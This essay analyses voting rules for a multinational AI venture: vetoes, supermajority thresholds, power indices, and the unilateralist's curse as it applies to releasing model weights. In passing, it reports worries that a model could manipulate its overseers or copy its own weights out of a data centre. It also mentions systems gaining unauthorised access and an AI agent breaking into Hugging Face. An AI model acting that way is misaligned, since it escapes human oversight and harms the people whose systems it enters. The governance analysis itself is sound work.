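# Vetoes and supermajority thresholds over training and deployment in a multinational AI venture

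## What a joint AI venture decides and what it means to block

A joint AI venture is an organisation that several states own and govern together in order to train and deploy advanced AI models. Earlier shared projects include the particle physics laboratory CERN and Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that ran communications satellites from 1964. States might consider a joint venture partly because of the expense, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, by the estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They might also want control, because a state outside somebody else's project has no say over what the project builds or who gets to use it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched a partnership of companies and allied governments under American leadership. In *What an international project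 to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the research organisation Forethought offers a draft treaty concrete enough to debate, though it warns that the specifics are almost certainly off. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

In December 2026, the strongest models come from private companies, and no multinational body decides on frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable models of the day. As recently as September, government leaders used *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) to ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution for such models. Seven European states and the European Commission launched a shared research lab on 2 December, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), but it should start work only in the second quarter of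 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. In July, 29 countries agreed to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, whose stated aims are international cooperation and global governance, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

### The decisions, in order

Over the life of one model, the members would have to settle about eight questions. The first is whether to begin a large training run, which would tie up money, electricity and a large share of the venture's chips for months. Members who regret the decision can stop the run and write off what they have spent, provided they notice the problem in time. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, argues that a powerful enough model could do harm before training ends. It might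 manipulate the people who oversee it or copy its weights out of the data centre. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter it. She is writing about a project run by the US government alone, but the technical steps are the same for a multinational one.

Scaling up means making the next training run bigger than any before it. Forethought wants the venture to fund runs three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead that it can slow down at dangerous moments. But nobody can predict well what a larger model will be able to do. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore require technical staff to report to the project's leadership each time effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set factor. When she wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for tests at every twofold increase,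 Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If a bigger model alarmed the members, they could shelve it, but the engineers would still know how to build it.

The next step is using the model internally, which outsiders cannot see. Staff use it for research, including research on its successor. Although they could switch it off the next day, Hastings-Woodhouse counts internal deployment among the potentially irreversible decisions. She points out that a thief could take the weights, and that a model that is good at AI research could advance the work faster than humans can follow. The leaders who signed the September call say that capable systems have already gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

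A controlled release lets outsiders use the model through an app or an interface for other software, while the venture keeps the weights on its own machines. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can still do after such a release: monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and withdraw the model. The members can therefore end a controlled release at any time, but they can't take back what users have already obtained from it, such as working code for a cyberattack.

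Publishing the weights removes all those powers at once, for every copy that anyone has downloaded. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which is a real obstacle for casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can use to one whose weights, data and code can all be downloaded freely and used without restriction. At the three most open levels, the weights are public and cannot be recalled. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise holds that developers keep some control at every level short of public download and none after it.

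Handing weights to member states falls somewhere in between. Belfield says a venture could share a model with its members either by serving everyone centrally or by transferring the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would then adapt the model and offer it locally. He compares the transfer to shipping low-enriched uranium from a central plant to power stations, with inspectors to check that nobody diverts any. The comparison slightly understates how hard weights are to control. Missing uranium shows up as a shortfall in the accounts, but copying a file creates no shortfall because the original stays in place. The members would know who had received the weights and could demand them back, but they would have to take the recipient's word that no copy remained.

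The remaining decisions, pausing and resuming, can come up at any stage. Pausing is the easiest decision here to reverse, though it delays the work, leaves chips idle and may reduce the lead over rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that halting a single run is technically simple but getting the permissions takes a long time. Frontier model developers that signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) in November promised to have shutdown mechanisms that also cover training and internal use. Deciding to resume is similar to deciding to start, except that someone has already found a reason to stop.

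### Mistakes that last and mistakes that pass

Members who wrongly refuse to publish a model's weights can correct the error at their next meeting, but no later vote can undo a wrongful publication. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases "one-directional" because a developer cannot close a model once it is open. They conclude that evaluators should set lower warning levels for dangerous abilities when a developer plans to publish. The framework is a joint product of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models itself, so it is not a closed developer's criticism of its competitors.

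Refusing to release a model's weights also has drawbacks. Open weights let people without hundreds of millions of dollars study a model, test it for flaws and adapt it to languages that big companies neglect. The *International AI Safety Report* says these benefits may outweigh the risk for models too weak to be dangerous. A long enough delay can have much the same effect as a refusal. The same report put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent tests, so weights that a venture holds back for a year may be of little use by the time it publishes them. Still, the members can limit these losses by changing their minds, whereas they cannot recall a dangerous model once many people have downloaded it.

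A natural response is to require more votes for decisions whose mistakes would be hard to undo. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for reversible decisions, such as approving a new test method, and larger majorities for those that may be irreversible, including internal deployment and resuming after a pause. Forethought's draft would require two thirds of the votes for a list of major decisions, including choosing the company that builds the models, limiting the values that the company trains into them, deploying models, releasing weights and changing the treaty. Starting a training run is not on the list, and a simple majority decides anything not listed. Because the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, it could start a run even if every other member opposed it, as long as it followed a scaling policy that the members had adopted by a two-thirds vote.

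Hastings-Woodhouse would have a board approve the training run by supermajority before it starts, at the first of several checkpoints. Forethought would require the supermajority later. The two proposals differ over when a model becomes dangerous, which is a question of fact more than politics. Forethought's timing is right if the danger only begins once people use the model, but too late if someone can steal the weights during training or the model can escape on its own.

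### The voting terms

The examples here use the nine founding members in Forethought's proposal: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

A veto is the power of one member or body to stop a decision alone. For example, if the statutes let model weights leave the country that hosts the data centre only with that country's consent, the host can block a transfer even if eight members vote for it. A supermajority is a required share of the votes above one half, such as the two thirds that Forethought proposes for approving a deployment. Those votes are weighted, meaning that members hold different numbers of them according to their stake in the project.

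A blocking minority is a group of members whose refusal keeps a proposal below its threshold. Forethought also wants two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands could therefore block a release together, though none could alone.

A decision is made by consensus when nobody formally objects, often without a vote. For example, the chair proposes delaying a release by a month, asks for objections, hears none and records the decision. A member that dislikes the delay, but not enough to say so in front of the others, has allowed it. Unanimity means that nobody votes against the proposal.

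The default is what happens if the members reach no decision. Forethought's treaty would forbid members to train their own models with more than 10^27 FLOP unless the venture approves. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the threshold is about fifty times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. If the venture never votes, the member may not train. A run already under way usually has the opposite default, since it continues until someone stops it.

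Belfield doubted that allies would get a vote at all. Every voting system he looked at risked either gridlock or an outvoted United States, and he thought it more likely that the United States would make the decisions and inform or consult the others. Allies could still block by leaving and taking their money and chip factories with them, but each could do this only once.

### Permission vetoes and restriction vetoes

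Whether a veto restrains a joint AI venture depends on what the venture may do by default. Most discussion of vetoes over AI assumes that they are a restraint. A permission veto is one, because it blocks an approval the venture needs before it can go ahead. A restriction veto blocks a new limit on what the venture is already allowed to do.

Three members might agree on the facts and differ only in how much risk they will accept. Suppose A will accept a training run with up to a 1 percent chance of a serious accident, B up to 3 percent and C up to 10 percent. (These figures are illustrative, since nobody can yet estimate the risk of a real run this precisely.) If each member can veto permission for a run, A will block a run with a 2 percent risk that B and C would accept, and no run with a risk above 1 percent will ever start. If runs instead go ahead unless the members forbid them, and each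 member can veto the ban, a run with a 6 percent risk will go ahead because C will veto the ban that A and B want. All three will agree to stop a run only if its risk is above 10 percent.

| Risk of the run | All three must agree to start it | Two of the three decide | All three must agree to forbid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | goes ahead | goes ahead | goes ahead |
| 2% | blocked | goes ahead | goes ahead |
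| 6% | blocked | blocked | goes ahead |
| 15% | blocked | blocked | blocked |

The most cautious member sets the limit when any member can veto permission for a run, and the most risk-tolerant member sets it when any member can veto a restriction. Under a simple majority, the median member sets it. Supermajority rules shift the limit in the same directions as vetoes, but less far. Suppose nine members have one vote each and the threshold is six. If starting a run takes six votes, the limit is what the fourth most cautious member will accept. If stopping a run takes six votes, the limit is what the sixth most cautious member will accept. A high threshold is therefore not cautious in itself, because it makes the default harder to change, and the default may be to keep a data centre running at full power.

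This also happens when members tolerate the same level of risk but disagree about how risky the run is. If they would all accept a risk of up to 3 percent, the highest risk estimate decides the outcome under permission vetoes and the lowest decides it under restriction vetoes.

The example assumes that going ahead is the riskier course, which is usually true of a new training run but not always of a release. Suppose the venture already offers a model with a known security hole, and its engineers have built a replacement without it. If a member uses a permission veto to block the replacement, the faulty model stays in service, so voting for the release is the more cautious choice.

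A venture can also change what a veto blocks, without changing anyone's voting rights, by putting an end date on its approvals. If approval for a controlled service has no end date, withdrawing the service after launch is a new restriction, and a member with a veto can block it even if all the others have come to distrust the model. If the approval lapses after six months, that member needs everyone's consent to keep the service running.

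Drafters are most likely to leave the default unclear in rules about pauses. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any worried technician halt a training run, require more senior approval the longer the halt lasts, and require a supermajority of the board to resume. If the board splits evenly, there is no majority to extend the pause and no supermajority to end it. The rules could then mean either that the pause expires and training restarts, or that training stays paused until enough members vote to resume.

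## How vote shares and thresholds create blocking power

A member can block a proposal alone if everyone else's combined votes fall short of the threshold. If the threshold is q and the member's share is w, the others hold 1 − w, so the member has a veto when 1 − w is less than q, or equivalently when w is more than 1 − q. A veto requires more than a third of the votes at a two-thirds threshold, and more than 15 percent at an 85 percent threshold. The same formula applies to a group's combined share.

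The margins can be thin. At the Beijing-based Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), the biggest decisions need three quarters of the votes, so blocking one takes more than 25 percent. China has 26.06 percent, according to the Center for Global Development. In the EU, most laws need the support of countries with 65 percent of the population, and Germany has 18.59 percent. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2023) points out that Germany could block a law alone if the threshold rose to 82 percent and the EU dropped its rule that blocking takes at least four countries.

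Drafters also have to choose between "at least" and "more than". If a proposal needs more than half the votes, a member with exactly half can block it. If it needs at least half, that member can pass any proposal alone but cannot block one that all the others support, so the two sides could pass contradictory proposals.

### A venture with four members

Suppose member A holds 50 percent of the votes, B holds 20, and C and D hold 15 each. There are 16 possible combinations of members in favour of a proposal, from nobody to everybody. A proposal passes if its supporters hold at least the threshold share of votes, so the threshold determines how many of the 16 combinations are enough.

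| Threshold | Combinations that can pass a proposal | Members with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 of 16 | A |
| 67% | 5 of 16 | A |
| 85% | 3 of 16 | A and B |
| 86% | 1 of 16 | A, B, C and D |

At a 51 percent threshold, A needs any one other member. At 67 percent, A needs either B or both C and D, since A and C together hold only 65 percent (50 + 15). At 85 percent, A and B must agree and bring in C or D. At 86 percent, every member must agree.

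Raising the threshold by one percentage point, from 85 to 86 percent, gives two more members a veto. C and D hold 15 percent each, which equals 1 − q at the lower threshold and exceeds it at the higher one. A small share sale can also create a veto. If A sold C one percentage point while the threshold was 85 percent, C would hold 16 percent and could block alone.

Members can lose vetoes this way too. A venture that sells new shares to pay for each larger training run dilutes its existing members. At the 85 percent threshold, B loses its veto once newcomers hold a quarter of the votes, because its 20 percent will have shrunk to 15. If B wants a lasting veto over the release of model weights, it should ask for the statutes to grant it one by name, or for the right to buy enough of each new issue to keep its percentage.

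### Power to act, power to prevent action, and the Banzhaf index

Counting vetoes misses members who cannot block a decision alone but whose votes often affect the result. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed measures of power that include these members. Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices*, argues that Coleman's measures suit real institutions better than the indices most researchers use.

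Coleman's power to act is the number of combinations of members that can pass a proposal, divided by the number of all possible combinations. In the four-member venture, it is 7/16 (44 percent) at the 51 percent threshold and falls to 31, 19 and 6 percent as the threshold rises. In a nine-member venture that requires unanimity, it is 1/512.

The other measures rely on the idea of a critical member. A member is critical to a winning combination if the proposal would fail without its votes. At the 67 percent threshold, the five winning combinations are AB, ABC, ABD, ACD and ABCD. A is critical to all five. B is critical to the first three, but not to ABCD, because the other three members hold 80 percent. C and D are each critical only to ACD.

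A member's power to prevent action is the number of winning combinations to which it is critical, divided by the total number of winning combinations. The scores are 5/5 for A, 3/5 for B, and 1/5 each for C and D. A member with a score of 100 percent has a veto. Coleman's power to initiate action divides the same numerator by the number of losing combinations, here 11, which gives 5/11 for A, 3/11 for B, and 1/11 each for C and D.

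The Banzhaf index has two versions. The absolute version divides the same numerator by 2^(n−1), where n is the number of members. This gives the probability that a member's vote decides the matter if all the others vote at random, which is 5/8 for A. The normalised version divides each member's numerator by the sum of all members' numerators, here 5 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 10, so that the results add up to 100 percent.

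| Threshold | Power to prevent action: A / B / C and D each | Normalised Banzhaf index: A / B / C and D each |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100% / 14% / 14% | 70% / 10% / 10% |
| 67% | 100% / 60% / 20% | 50% / 30% / 10% |
| 85% | 100% / 100% / 33% | 37.5% / 37.5% / 12.5% |
| 86% | 100% / 100% / 100% | 25% / 25% / 25% |

Vote shares are a poor guide to power. With a 51 percent threshold, B has no more influence than C, despite holding five points more. With an 85 percent threshold, B has as much influence as A, with less than half as many votes. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) gives the example of Luxembourg, which had a vote in the Council of the early European Community from 1958 to 1972 but no influence over any result. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each and Luxembourg one, and a proposal needed 12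 of the 17. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

The Banzhaf column also seems to show A losing power as the threshold rises. A can block any decision at each of these thresholds, but its power to initiate action falls from 7/9 at 51 percent to 1/15 at 86 percent. According to Leech, John Maynard Keynes warned the Americans of this in 1943, when they wanted an 80 percent threshold for major decisions at the future IMF.

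As with vetoes, the default determines which of Coleman's two powers a worried member needs. This is the power to prevent action if a training run cannot start without a vote, and the power to initiate action if the run continues until the members stop it. Coleman's measures also work for thresholds far below half, as in his example of a fire alarm that anyone in the building may set off. If any one of the four members could order a pause, 15 of the 16 possible combinations of votes would stop the run.

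All these figures treat every combination of votes as equally likely, as though each member tossed a coin. Leech defends this as a way to describe what the rules allow, not how states will behave. Petróczy and Csató think EU countries vote more alike than this assumes, because a proposal that attracts some countries tends to attract others. They prefer the Shapley–Shubik index, which assumes that each proposal has its own level of appeal, between 0 and 100 percent, and that every member supports it with that probability. Under this index, the power shares hardly change (at the 67 percent threshold, A gets 58 percent and B gets 25), but with four members and an 86 percent threshold, the chance of agreement rises from 1 in 16 to 1 in 5. The coin-toss model therefore exaggerates gridlock among members who see the risks in much the same way, but it could understate gridlock in a venture whose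 members split into two camps.

### Double majorities

A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts, usually one of weighted votes and one of members. The AIIB's supermajority requires two thirds of the governors (one per member), who must together hold three quarters of the votes. EU laws need the support of 15 of the 27 countries, with 65 percent of the population between them.

Suppose the four-member venture requires at least three members to agree, in addition to 67 percent of the votes. A keeps its veto, but A and B can no longer pass a proposal by themselves, so four combinations can pass one instead of five. C and D can now block a proposal together, which their 30 percent of the votes did not allow before. Their power to prevent action rises from 20 to 50 percent each, while B's falls from 60 to 50 percent because B counts the same as any other member toward the three-member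 requirement.

Chowla, Oatham and Wren, in *Bridging the democratic deficit*, recommend a double majority for the IMF for this reason. They argue that rich countries would never give up votes but might accept a second count, which would preserve their blocking power and give poorer countries some too. They cite the Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects. When its members can't reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60 percent of members and 60 percent of contributions. By the time they wrote, it had never needed to hold such a vote. That is encouraging, but consensus may be harder to reach in an AI venture, because its members may not all want the next model, while members of a fund all want it to pay out.

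The drawback of a second threshold is that it can only make a proposal harder to pass. Petróczy and Csató calculate that 13.2 percent of all combinations of EU countries can pass a law. In 2023 a Franco-German working group proposed setting the thresholds for countries and population both at 60 percent. That would lower the population requirement but raise the number of countries required from 15 to 17, and the share of combinations that can pass a law would drop to 8.4 percent. Requiring 14 countries and 61 percent of the population would raise the share to 20.8 percent, without changing any country's Shapley–Shubik power index by more than 3.5 percent of its present value. So a voting body can reduce gridlock without redistributing much power, as long as it lowers both thresholds together.

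The EU's four-country rule limits blocking power. If fewer than four countries vote against a law, it passes whatever their population, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*. This rarely matters with 27 members, and Petróczy and Csató leave the rule out of their calculations because it affects only 21 combinations. It could matter a great deal in a small venture. If the four-member venture ignored objections from a single member, A would lose its veto, and B, C and D could pass a proposal with 50 percent of the votes.

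Rules also differ in how they treat abstentions and absences. An abstention in the EU's Council counts as a vote against. The AIIB measures its supermajority against the total voting power of all members, so a member that stays away makes the threshold harder to reach. The bank's ordinary decisions need only a majority of the votes cast.

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) summarises a trade-off described by the legal scholars Posner and Sykes. A higher threshold makes decisions harder to reach because more states must agree, but it also makes states more willing to join because it reduces the risk that a majority exploits the rest. A government that pays 2 percent of the cost of an AI venture will probably want more than 2 percent of the influence over its decisions.

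### Forethought's proposal

Forethought tries to give small founders that extra say while keeping the United States willing to take part. The United States would own 52 percent of the equity, and the eight other founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. Half of that 10 percent would be divided equally among those countries and half in proportion to population. The remaining 23 percent would be sold in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Votes would be proportional to equity, but only countries could vote.

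Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal, concedes in a footnote that this arrangement underrepresents most of humanity. It argues that the project needs the United States, which would not accept less influence.

Ordinary decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 percent of the votes, can pass or block them alone. Both of its Coleman powers are 100 percent, and everyone else's are zero. The other 48 percent of the votes cannot change the outcome, just as Luxembourg's vote could not change qualified-majority decisions in the original EEC Council.

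Major decisions take two thirds of the votes and, according to the main proposal, the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The draft treaty lists nine:

- which company builds the models
- what limits apply to the values that it trains into them
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies
- whether to turn away a country or company that is willing to join and follow the rules
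- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the venture's agreements

The United States could block all nine, since the others hold at most 48 percent of the votes. Its veto over the last item is a restriction veto, so if the United States broke the rules, it could block any response by the venture.

The founders' count gives the other eight some blocking power, because any four founders can block a release by refusing. If the eight hold equal stakes of 1.875 percent, four of them can block a release with 7.5 percent of the equity. If their stakes are unequal, the four smallest holders have even less. To block a release on votes alone, they would need more than a third of the total, which is over twice what all eight own.

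Finding four countries to block a major decision may be harder in practice than it sounds. The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance. If those four always sided with the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could still block a decision, but only if they all held together, so the United States would need to win over just one of them.

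The list omits starting, pausing and resuming a training run, so four founders cannot block those decisions. The proposal's kill switches and split model weights would, however, give founders ways to stop a model outside the voting rules. The list also omits permission for a member to train its own large model, so the United States could vote itself an exemption from the treaty's ban. The treaty also does not specify whether training may begin before the members agree on the scaling policy it must follow. If it may, members could block a strict policy in order to train without any policy.

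### Two thirds of what?

The proposal does not specify whether non-voting equity counts towards the total used to calculate the two-thirds threshold. Depending on the answer, the United States could decide these votes alone, or every founder could have a veto.

Suppose companies buy the whole 23 percent. If the venture leaves their non-voting equity out of the count, 77 points remain, and the United States holds 52 of them, or 67.5 percent, so it reaches two thirds alone. It would also reach two thirds if companies held only 22 points, because 52 is exactly two thirds of the remaining 78.

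It is also unclear whether countries in good standing vote with the 10 percent they receive. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership but promises non-members only a fraction of the profits and some other advantages.

| Who votes, and what the total includes | US share of the total | What the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| States own all 100 points and vote with them | 52% | 14.7 more points |
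| Companies own 23 points, which the total leaves out | 67.5% | nobody |
| The same, and the 10 points for good standing don't vote or count either | 77.6% | nobody |
| Only founders can vote, but the total includes all 100 points | 52% | all eight other founders |

The last row could describe the venture's first day, before it has sold any shares. The nine founders own 67 points and two thirds of 100 is 66.7, so any founder with more than a third of a point could block every major decision. If unsold shares do not count, the United States instead starts with at least 67.5 percent and falls below two thirds only as other states buy shares. If the 10 points vote, it falls below two thirds once those states have bought more than one point. The United States would then have a reason to prefer companies as buyers, and it could apparently choose the buyers by itself, since the sale of shares is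 not on the list of major decisions.

Much of this would be harmless with the founders' count in place, because the United States would need five other founders for a major decision even with 67.5 percent of the votes. Of the 512 possible combinations of founders, 93 could pass such a decision, a power to act of 18 percent. The normalised Banzhaf index would be 25 percent for the United States and about 9 percent for each of the others.

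But the draft treaty omits the founders' count and requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions. This is probably an oversight, as Forethought presents the treaty as a more detailed version of the same proposal. Under the draft text, if companies own the 23 points and those points are excluded from the total, the American share of the Banzhaf index would be 100 percent. The United States could deploy a model, publish its weights or rewrite the treaty against the wishes of every other member. If states had bought the 23 points instead, the United States would need support from others, but one newcomer with 15 percent would be enough, even if all eight other founders objected.

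Copying the AIIB's wording would remove the ambiguity but not the problem. "Total voting power of the members" clearly excludes shares that carry no votes, so the 67.5 percent figure would apply again. The United States could not meet a 70 percent threshold in that case, but it could if the 10 points for countries in good standing also carried no votes. Restoring the founders' count would work in both cases.

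## The unilateralist's curse and the case for vetoes over release

Nine governments that all want what is best for the world could still disagree about whether to publish a model's weights, because some would overestimate the benefits and others the dangers. If each government had a copy and was free to publish it, the most optimistic one would decide for all nine. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. It is a reason to require several members' consent for a release, but if every member had to consent, the most pessimistic one would decide for all nine.

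### How the curse works

In the model of the unilateralist's curse, N people can each take some action, such as publishing a discovery. The action has a true value, V*, which is positive if it would do more good than harm and negative otherwise. Nobody knows V*, so each person estimates it, with an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Everyone cares only about the common good, and the estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. But a harmful action goes ahead if even one person overestimates its value enough to think it good. If each person has a probability p of making that mistake, the probability that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

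Suppose the errors in people's estimates of an action's value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. One person would wrongly go ahead 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 percent, and with nine it is 79 percent. If the action is good and a few people are too cautious, someone else will go ahead.

The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

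The curse also works in reverse. If any one person can block an action, as with permission vetoes, too few good actions go ahead. Bostrom and his co-authors describe this as the same problem "with merely the sign reversed". They mention treaties that every signatory must ratify and vetoes in the UN Security Council, though they add that some of those vetoes presumably reflect national interests rather than honest estimates of the common good. Giving every member of a venture a permission veto would therefore lead to too few releases instead of too many.

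The paper's remedy, the principle of conformity, is that people who could act or block alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. One way to do this is to pool evidence and arguments, but people often still disagree after a full briefing, and the evidence may be dangerous to share. Another is for each person to discount their own estimate, as sensible bidders do in an auction. Under the paper's assumptions, each of four people able to act alone should do so only if they estimate the value of acting at more than 1, instead of more than 0.

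People can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a rule. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, since tall people are no more optimistic than others. A majority vote does better because it follows the median estimate and so ignores extreme ones. In the paper's simulations with five people, it does almost as well as someone who knows the true value. American biologists followed the principle in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

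Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. If only those able to act can vote, the vote excludes everyone who never acquired the ability because they thought the action was a bad idea. For example, a government that refused to join an AI venture because it considered large models too dangerous would have no say in whether the venture releases its models. They also suggest a reason to exclude anyone who would go ahead whatever the result. By that argument, a member that won't promise to abide by a vote on releasing weights should not take part in it.

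### Why weights fit the model

One party's decision to publish a model's weights is final for everyone, because nobody can recall the copies. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out that each developer now makes this decision alone, with no shared standards. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, governments recognise restricting publication as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for doing it.

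Well-informed people also disagree about the value of a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a joint letter against US restrictions on open weights after the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a powerful open model, in July 2026. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban in a statement the company published, but he called for mandatory safety tests before release and disputed the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The two sides agree that a release is irreversible but disagree about whether it does good. Both also have financial interests,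 which the model of the curse leaves out, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

Weights can also leak without anyone deciding to release them. In 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA model on the forum 4chan a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code, but no weights, for its programming tool Claude Code. The company blamed human error in packaging a release.

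Suppose nine members each hold a copy of the weights, and each copy has an illustrative 2 percent chance of leaking in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 17 percent, even if the members voted unanimously against publication. A voting rule can control release only if no member has a complete copy that it can use or lose by itself.

### Nine members who are each wrong 10 percent of the time

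Suppose the venture keeps the weights in one place and nine members, each judging independently, cast one vote each on whether to publish them. Each member has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmful release for a good one, and the same chance of the reverse error. In the original model, the harmful release has a true value of about −1.28.

If any one member may release the weights, a harmful release is prevented only if all nine judge it correctly. The probability that they all do is 0.9^9, or 39 percent, so the harmful release goes ahead 61 percent of the time. If release requires unanimity, a harmful release happens only if all nine are wrong, which has a probability of one in a billion. But a good release then requires all nine to be right, so the members block 61 percent of good releases.

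Thresholds between the two extremes work much better than either extreme. If a release needs six votes, the members approve about 0.006 percent of harmful releases, because six or more members must be wrong at once. They block 0.8 percent of good releases, because four or more members must be wrong to block one.

| Votes needed to release | Harmful releases that go ahead | Good releases blocked | Best rule if a harmful release costs this many times as much as a blocked good one |
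|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | almost none | almost never the best rule |
| 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% | 1/9 to 9 |
| 6 | 0.006% | 0.8% | 9 to 729 |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 5.3% | 729 to about 59,000 |
| 8 | 0.000008% | 23% | about 59,000 to 4.8 million |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 61% | over 4.8 million |

The last column assumes that harmful and good releases are equally likely to come up for a vote. Each vote in favour then multiplies the odds that the release is good by nine, and each vote against divides them by nine. With six votes for and three against, the odds are 9^3, or 729 to 1, that the release is good. Releasing on six votes is therefore worth the risk unless a harmful release is more than 729 times as bad as blocking a good one.

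Unanimity is better than a six-of-nine threshold only if a harmful release does over about 9,400 times as much harm as blocking a beneficial one. Even then, a threshold of seven would be better than both, and unanimity becomes the best threshold only when that ratio is above 4.8 million. These figures also depend on how often harmful proposals arise. If only one proposal in ten is harmful, the ratio must be about 85,000 for unanimity to be better than six of nine.

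These results depend even more on how well the members judge releases. If each member is wrong 30 percent of the time, a six-of-nine threshold lets through 2.5 percent of harmful releases, and unanimity is better once a harmful release is about 27 times as bad as a blocked good one. But unanimity would also block 96 percent of good releases, so the venture would publish almost nothing. Members who know they judge releases badly might gain more from better tests than from a higher threshold.

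The ratio of the harm from releasing a model to the harm from withholding it is very uncertain and will differ from model to model. Amodei fears that a capable enough model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly, while a defence would take years at best. For such a model, a ratio in the thousands or millions is easy to justify. For a weaker model, the two harms can be comparable. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but safeguards blocked their requests because they contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open model they could run themselves.

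*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes this incident and argues that withholding a model delays only the people who can't get something similar elsewhere. A state agency or criminal group may be able to steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, while a small organisation defending itself often cannot. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers need about a year on average to find a substitute and defenders need nearly a year and a half, so withholding the model gives those attackers a head start. But releasing the model also helps casual attackers who might never have found a substitute, so Commey does not conclude that release is better. Voters would therefore need to estimate the effect on each group, but Commey says the key quantities have not been measured.

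### When all the members make the same mistake

The calculation's most doubtful assumption is that the members' errors are independent. Under Forethought's proposal, one chosen company would build the models, and the members would probably all read the same test results. Five of the nine founders also share intelligence with each other. All nine would profit if the venture's models sold well, so they might be too ready to believe that a release is safe.

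Suppose that in one harmful case out of twenty, a gap in the tests leads all nine members to think the model is safe, while in the other nineteen they judge independently as before. The six-of-nine rule now lets through 5 percent of harmful releases, nearly 800 times as many as before. Requiring unanimity gains almost nothing, because nine members with the same blind spot catch no more than one would. It also lets through 5 percent of harmful releases, and it still blocks 61 percent of good ones.

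A veto held by someone who relies on different evidence works much better here. Suppose a release needs six of the nine votes and the consent of a reviewer who runs separate tests and has no share in the profits. The reviewer catches half of the harmful releases that all the members miss, but wrongly objects to 10 percent of good ones. The share of harmful releases that go ahead falls from 5 to 2.5 percent, while the share of good releases blocked rises from 0.8 to about 11 percent. The extra veto is worth having if a harmful release does more than about four times as much harm as blocking a good one. If all errors were independent, including the reviewer's, the veto would be worth having only if a harmful release did more than about 1,700 times as much harm.

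This is a stronger argument for a veto than the curse itself, which a supermajority already handles well. But it supports a veto only for someone in a different position from the members, such as a board of experts with its own access to the model. Giving a veto to another government that reads the same report would add that government's mistaken objections and prevent few additional dangerous releases.

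### Do institutions and good judgement already solve the problem?

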